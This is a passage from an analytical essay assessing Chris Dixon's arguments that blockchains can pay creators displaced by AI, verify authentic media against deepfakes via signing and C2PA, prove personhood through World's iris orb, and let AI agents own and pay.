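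Dixon's model for a better arrangement is the video game industry. League of Legends and Fortnite are free to play and make money from virtual goods, which players buy largely as status symbols. Nintendo at first fought people who streamed its games, but the industry came to see streaming as free publicity. Dixon says games have grown to $180 billion a year in revenue while other media have stagnated. He thinks writers and artists should let their work circulate freely and sell something scarce alongside it, much as a painter sells the canvas and doesn't worry about photographs of it.

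In this model, fans pay for virtual goods, which Dixon wants to be NFTs so that the seller can't take them back. But Fortnite and League of Legends sell virtual goods from their companies' own databases, so their success is evidence for the business model and not for the blockchain. The model also suits some creators much better than others. Players buy a costume because other players will see it, but someone looking up how long to boil an egg has no such reason to buy anything. Dixon told McKinsey that creators had sold many billions of dollars' worth of NFTs, but he gave no source, and none of his examples was a website that had replaced its lost search traffic this way.

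Collaborative storytelling is a more ambitious idea, and Dixon told Albergotti that it might be his favourite in crypto. Fans would build a fictional world together, as volunteers build Wikipedia, and receive tokens according to how much they contributed. Fans who disagreed about the plot could split off their own version. The best worlds would become films, and the fans would share the proceeds. They would also promote the story for free, whereas Hollywood says it costs $300 million to market a film, an expense Dixon blames for all the sequels.

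Studios and audiences would eventually pay for this, but until a film appeared, the tokens' value would depend on what other people hoped they would be worth. Dixon would use a blockchain for his usual reason, that a company in charge would eventually change the rules, but other problems are harder. Somebody has to decide how much each contribution was worth, and paying by contribution encourages people to submit as much material as they can, which AI makes very easy. A studio would also want one party who can sign over the film rights, which is complicated if thousands of people own the story and some have left with their own version.

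In January 2024 Dixon said that a16z had made a few investments in the idea but that "no one has proven it yet". When he told Cowen in March 2025 about fan communities making AI-generated serials, he was still making a prediction.

Story Protocol, an a16z investment that Dixon described to George in February 2025, comes closer to the original problem. An artist registers a picture, song or character on a blockchain, together with the terms on which others may use it. The record mirrors a legal contract under existing copyright law. Someone else could put the character in a new story without negotiating, as long as they paid the artist, say, 10% of their revenue. Dixon argued that the blockchain creates an open market in which small creators can set terms, whereas today only large companies can make deals. He said OpenAI had paid the picture library Shutterstock $100 million.

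The people who reuse the work would pay if they had to. But a blockchain can't verify that the person registering a picture made it, or stop anyone from copying it from somewhere else. Enforcement would still fall to the courts. If the courts decide that AI companies may train on published work without permission, those companies will have little reason to buy a training licence from Story or anyone else. If they require permission, an ordinary database of licences might be enough. Dixon called the project "a great vision" but gave no figures for works registered or royalties paid.

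He had also suggested to McKinsey that creators could pool their work through a blockchain network and bargain with AI companies as a group. This addresses a weakness, since a single recipe site has no leverage over Google. But songwriters have long licensed their music collectively through organisations that don't use a blockchain. A blockchain might keep the group's administrator honest about fees, but it wouldn't make an AI company negotiate.

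Paying creators was no longer among the main uses Dixon gave for blockchains when he renamed his fund in October 2026.

### Remedies without a token

Dixon told George in 2025 that the answer "doesn't have to be a crypto-based solution". When Cowen asked what he would advise a magazine like The Atlantic to do, Dixon said the problem was structural and that no single publication could do much about it.

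Licensing is the most direct alternative, because AI companies pay for the content they use. PPC Land reports that Reddit earned $549 million from advertising in one quarter but only $36 million from data licences. Most sites have nothing like Reddit's enormous archive, which AI companies badly want. Agarwal and Sen warn that small publishers lack the bargaining power to get such deals. They add that a licence fee doesn't replace the readers who might have come back or subscribed.

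Smaller sites could in theory charge AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, but only if they can block crawlers that don't pay. Google made this difficult because a site that blocked its crawler would also disappear from its search results. In June 2026 Britain's competition regulator ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI search features, and gave it up to nine months to comply. UCLA Anderson Review also reports that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, planned to block Google's mixed-use crawlers by default for customers that run ads, starting in September 2026. Sites are closing themselves off, as Dixon predicted, but to crawlers as well as readers.

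Setting the price for crawling is another difficulty. The recipe site in the example above loses $460 for every million searches with a summary. At one cent per page, the crawler would have to fetch 46,000 pages to cover that loss, but Google could fetch a recipe once and use it in thousands of answers. A fee for each answer would match the loss more closely. Opting out wouldn't solve the problem on its own either, because Google can write the summary from another site's recipe, and the site that opted out would still lose the clicks.

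Dixon told George that the legal question about copyright is whether an AI system copies its training data or learns from it. He expected Congress to settle this with a compromise between media and technology companies, because the issue was too important to leave to judges. He had already told Albergotti, when discussing the New York Times lawsuit, that a court's decision might be legally correct without being right for society.

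Lawsuits have produced some large payments. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it downloaded from pirate libraries, after a judge ruled that the training itself was fair use. But that payment was compensation for past piracy, while websites keep losing visitors every month. Copyright also protects the wording of a recipe but not the fact that an egg takes eight minutes to boil. Even if publishers won a clear victory, AI companies might still be free to answer many of the questions that used to bring people to publishers' sites.

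### Photography and film

Dixon's most hopeful argument is that AI may create more work for artists than it destroys. He told George and Cowen that photography took over much of realistic painting. Painters turned to abstraction, and photography led to film, a previously impossible art form that grew into an industry. AI might similarly replace illustration and lead to something new, perhaps in games or virtual worlds. He also expects people to want more of what only humans can offer, citing the popularity of live concerts.

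This may well be right about art, but it is little comfort to illustrators. A portrait painter who lost customers to the camera in the 1850s could not wait forty years for the cinema, and might not have been good at making films. Dixon thinks the phase in which AI mostly replaces existing work could last 20 years. He asked Cowen, "what's our plan for graphic designers?" and didn't claim to have an answer for the people whose work is replaced.

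Film also had a source of revenue, because cinemas could charge admission. A new art form made with AI would need its own way to make money, and a recipe site would still need visitors.

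## The claim that blockchains can prove what is real and who is human

On The Network State Podcast in January 2024, Dixon listed everyday checks he thought AI was breaking. He said that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs, "don't work anymore", that people can no longer spot a fraudulent email by its clumsy wording, and that a familiar voice on the phone may be an AI imitation.

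Dixon thought people would not put up with constant fraud, so either a company like Facebook or a shared public service would provide a new way to prove that things are real. He wanted technologists to build the public version first. He cited Google as a precedent. The early web had no system for judging the reputation of websites, and Google built a private one and made a fortune.

Dixon was right about CAPTCHAs. In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich built a program that solved all the picture puzzles they tried from Google's widely used reCAPTCHA v2. But his email example shows that cryptography can help without a blockchain. Most large mail services already sign their messages, and the receiving service checks the signature against a key in the domain name system, which Dixon admires. This makes it hard for a thief to forge mail from a bank's own domain. The thief can still register a similar-looking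 domain and sign mail from there, and the customer has to notice the difference.

Dixon told Albergotti that blockchains were a "very natural antidote" to deepfakes, realistic fake videos and recordings made with AI. On the podcast, released three days earlier, he went further, saying "it's the only answer" to deepfakes and to proving who is a person. Srinivasan had just said that crypto could make things real again "with cryptographic signing", so "it" could mean either cryptography or the blockchain industry. The claim is plausible for cryptography but much harder to defend for blockchains.

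### What a signed video proves

Dixon gave Albergotti the example of a video published by Semafor. Semafor would create two linked keys, keep one secret and publish the other. It would run the finished video through a formula that produces a short fingerprint and sign the fingerprint with the secret key. It would post the fingerprint and signature on a blockchain, which dates the entry. A viewer's software could compute the fingerprint of its own copy, find the entry and check the signature with the public key.

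A match proves that whoever holds Semafor's secret key vouched for that exact file. The blockchain adds a public, dated record that Semafor can't quietly delete, which would matter if it later denied publishing the video or went out of business. Neither the match nor the record proves that the events in the video happened. The blockchain also doesn't show that the key belongs to Semafor, since an impostor could register one under the same name. Semafor could show which key is its own by posting its public key on its website.

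Poynter points out that changing a single pixel breaks the match, so a working system also has to record legitimate edits. Social networks routinely compress uploaded videos, which would also change the fingerprint.

This system would work well if someone put Semafor's logo on a fake video, because the fake would have no valid signature. It works less well if a bystander films a police officer beating someone and nobody signs the file. Viewers can't conclude anything from the missing signature, because most genuine videos don't have one either. If viewers learned to distrust unsigned videos, the officer could more easily dismiss this one as a fake. Semafor could interview witnesses, confirm the location and then sign the video, but its journalists would have done the verifying.

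Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that people were already calling real footage from Syria fake fifteen years ago. That led his human rights group, WITNESS, to start building tools for verifiable filming.

Suppose Semafor is fooled and signs a false video. The signature is still valid, and viewers who rely on it will trust the fake more than they otherwise would. The record is useful afterwards because it shows who vouched for the video and when. *Why Content Provenance Won't Solve the Trust Problem* (Footen, Silverman and Michael, 2026) similarly argues that a record of where content came from improves accountability, but people still have to decide what to believe.

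A white paper from Princeton's DeCenter (2024) describes a more ambitious use of blockchains, in which people would submit evidence for a claim and validators would rule on it, with financial incentives to discourage false claims. This might work when the truth soon becomes public. But the validators weren't present at the beating, and if the system paid them for agreeing with the majority, they would have a reason to guess what the others would say.

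Blockchains are not the only answer to deepfakes, and in these two cases they help little. White says in Citation Needed that Dixon's book gives weak arguments for each of its proposed uses of blockchains, including countering deepfakes, and leaves out earlier blockchain projects that tried them and failed to catch on.

### Content credentials and Apple's camera

The main system for signing media doesn't need a blockchain. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, publishes a standard for attaching signed information to files. According to gen-ai.news' *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real* (2026), these "content credentials" can record which camera took a picture, which software edited it and whether AI was involved. The signatures rely on certificates, much as secure websites do. Poynter compares the credentials to a nutrition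 label, since they can describe an AI image as well as a photograph.

Several manufacturers now support the C2PA standard. Google's Pixel 10 phone began attaching credentials to the photos it takes in 2025. But *Reality is losing the deepfake war*, a February 2026 episode of the technology podcast Decoder, argued that C2PA was largely failing because too few services had adopted it and its data was easy to remove or ignore. It also blamed the large platforms' mixed motives, since they profit from spreading content while investing heavily in tools that generate it.

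A blockchain could help when a platform removes the data inside a file, because a record kept outside the file survives. Viewers would need a looser fingerprint that still matches the file after compression. But an ordinary public database could store these fingerprints too, and platforms would still have to show people the result, which Dixon's proposal gives them no new reason to do.

Signing can also fail in the camera. In September 2025 a photographer showed that a Nikon Z6III would sign a picture from elsewhere if the user combined it with a new shot in multiple-exposure mode. Nikon suspended the signing service and revoked the certificates. A blockchain would have preserved the misleading signatures along with the good ones.

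Privacy is another problem. Masnick (2026) describes a scenario from WITNESS in which a documentary maker gives her name, email and country when she installs C2PA-enabled software. She later wants to send damning footage to reporters anonymously, but the credentials might identify her. If that information were on a permanent public record, nobody could remove it.

In September 2026 Apple did what Dixon had predicted when it announced Reference Image, an optional iPhone camera mode that certifies a picture as a real photograph taken within a specific period (Apple, 2026). InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) explains that the iPhone 18 Pro signs the data at the sensor, and Apple's cloud then turns it into a finished image under Apple's signature. Apple criticises C2PA because it attaches information only after capture, so a failure anywhere in the editing chain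 can mislead viewers. Apple also warns that C2PA can put photographers at risk by linking a picture to a person or a device.

Developers quickly pointed out that someone could use the mode to photograph a fake image on a screen, and the camera would certify the photograph as genuine. They also noted that the photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Gregory still welcomed the feature, because he had been asking for something like it for more than a decade.

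Apple's move supports Dixon's warning about companies, but C2PA complicates his alternative by showing that a shared service doesn't have to be a blockchain. C2PA is an open standard, closer to email than to Ethereum. Adobe, Microsoft and Google all back it, so a lack of money is unlikely to be the main reason for its slow adoption, even if that may resemble the defeat of RSS.

The standard may prove most useful to people whose real footage others call fake. In *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, a Japanese article about proving that wartime footage is real, 小寺 (2026) writes that people had hoped C2PA would expose fakes, but AI video is now so convincing that the standard's value lies in proving what is genuine. 小寺 uses Ukraine's public broadcaster as the example, and adds that Japanese broadcasters can't carry C2PA credentials in their television signal.

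### World and proof of personhood

A signature can show that an account holder controls a key, but one person or program can control thousands of keys. Proof of personhood is meant to show that a human is behind an account, ideally without revealing who it is. In February 2025, Dixon told George that the best way to do this was with cryptography and a blockchain. His example was World, an a16z-backed project co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

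To join, a person looks into a metal sphere called an orb, which photographs their irises and turns the pattern into a code. The system compares this code with those of everyone already enrolled, to stop anyone from joining twice. If the code is new, the person's phone creates a secret, and a matching entry goes onto a public list on a blockchain.

When a website asks for proof, the phone shows mathematically that its secret matches some entry on the list, without revealing which. It also sends a number that stays the same for that person on that site but is different on every other site. The site can therefore refuse a second account, and two sites can't use the numbers to track someone.

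The blockchain keeps the list public and hard to alter. But the difficult decision, whether the scanned eyes belong to a new human being, is made before anything is recorded there. If a faulty orb approved a thousand people who don't exist, the blockchain would record them all.

World also needs far more users. When it launched in the United States in May 2025, it said it had verified about 12 million people. That is about one in 400 internet users, based on Dixon's figure of five billion. A website that required World's credential would have turned away nearly everyone. Alex Blania of Tools for Humanity, the company behind the orb, argued in a 2026 a16z podcast, *How Bots, Deepfakes and AI Agents Are Forcing a New Internet Identity*, that social networks, dating apps and video-calling services would soon require proof that users are human.

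Regulators have objected mainly to how World collects and keeps biometric data. In March 2024 Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting the data, citing complaints that it had scanned minors and didn't let people withdraw their consent. In January 2025 Brazil's regulator banned it from paying people for scans, saying the money could distort their consent. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the data it had collected there.

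World replies that it doesn't keep iris pictures by default, and that it splits each code among several organisations so that none of them can read it. StationLM's *Alex Blania on Proof of Human and Building World's Identity Network* summarises the company's case that this can establish that each user is unique, without centralised surveillance. When Bavaria's regulator ordered World to let users delete their data fully, the company appealed, arguing that the codes were already anonymous.

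This dispute is hard to resolve because World promises only one credential per person. To guarantee that, it has to keep something derived from each person's body, whether or not a regulator counts it as personal data. If it erased all the data derived from someone's iris, that person could enrol again as somebody new.

A verified person can also lend or sell their credential to someone running a bot. In 2023, before World's public launch, Chinese media reported that dealers were selling credentials from people in Cambodia and Kenya for $30 or less. World later added a check that compares the phone user's face with the picture taken at enrolment. This makes an outright sale harder, but the owner could still pass the check and then let a bot use the account.

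World's credential can't show whether a human wrote a particular message, but it still makes it expensive to open fake accounts in large numbers. At $30 per credential, 10,000 accounts would cost $300,000, whereas a program that solves CAPTCHAs could open them for very little. A site could also ban a misused credential, and the owner could not replace it by opening a new account. But someone who sold theirs because they needed $30 might be locked out of that site for good.

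Other organisations could issue the credentials. Dixon noted that World also lets people sign up with passports, which relies on governments to say who exists. The a16z crypto podcast *Trends for 2025* mentions Clear, an American identity company, and Aadhaar, India's national system, which has enrolled more than a billion people using fingerprints and iris scans. In 2024 a group including researchers from OpenAI and Microsoft proposed "personhood credentials" that governments or other trusted institutions could issue, using similar mathematics to protect privacy. People could choose among several issuers, but someone who enrolled with three might count as three people.

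World has features of both a company and a public service, the two options Dixon presents. Its list is public, but a private company developed the orb, and investors including a16z stand to profit if websites come to depend on World. By Dixon's reasoning about networks, users should ask whether they could leave. Someone who stops trusting World can switch to another issuer only if websites accept that issuer.

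### Machines as owners and workers

Dixon wants to stop machines from passing as people, but he is happy for them to work openly with people. On The Network State Podcast, he imagined AI systems joining the fans who write a story together. He compared these systems to the bots that already fix commas on Wikipedia. An AI might suggest "a little more flourish" in the third act, and Dixon said that "if they're doing a good job, they should get paid". The money would presumably go to the programmer who set up the AI.

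This is reasonable, since a good plot idea is good whoever suggests it. But because contributors would be paid in tokens, a person running a thousand AI writers could own most of the story. The community would have to limit what any one person could earn, which would again require proof of personhood.

Srinivasan also said on the podcast that an algorithm, or even a robot, can now own property, and Dixon replied that his book had a section on payments between machines. When Cowen suggested on Conversations with Tyler in 2025 that NFTs could become the property system for AIs, Dixon called it "the right way to do it". A program that holds the secret key to a token can spend it, but courts don't generally treat a program as a person who can legally own things. If it buys stolen goods, someone will look for the human or company behind it. Dixon recognised that liability and rules against money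 laundering raised many questions. He said a16z had just invested in a company building stablecoin payments for AI agents.

Dixon's practical argument was that AIs can't open bank accounts or send money. But an agent can use its owner's account. In 2025 Coinbase launched x402, a system that lets programs pay for web services in stablecoins, while Visa and Mastercard announced ways for agents to pay by card. That September, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe added a checkout to ChatGPT that used ordinary payment methods.

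The trillions of dollars in stablecoin transfers that Dixon cited to Cowen are poor evidence that agents are buying things. Visa and the data firm Allium Labs found that only $149 billion of the $2.2 trillion transferred in April 2024 was ordinary payment activity. Much of the rest came from trading programs and large traders, so machines were moving a lot of money, but mostly for speculation.

Stablecoins make the most sense for very small payments. Dixon told Cowen that a transfer now takes about a second and costs about a penny. A typical American card fee for an online purchase is 2.9% plus 30 cents, so it wouldn't make sense for an AI agent to use a card for a one-cent payment to read a web page. Even the stablecoin fee would double the price. For a $200 hotel room, the card costs the hotel about $6, but the customer can dispute the charge if the room doesn't exist. A website with a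 regular AI customer could also keep count and send one bill for $10,000 after a million pages.
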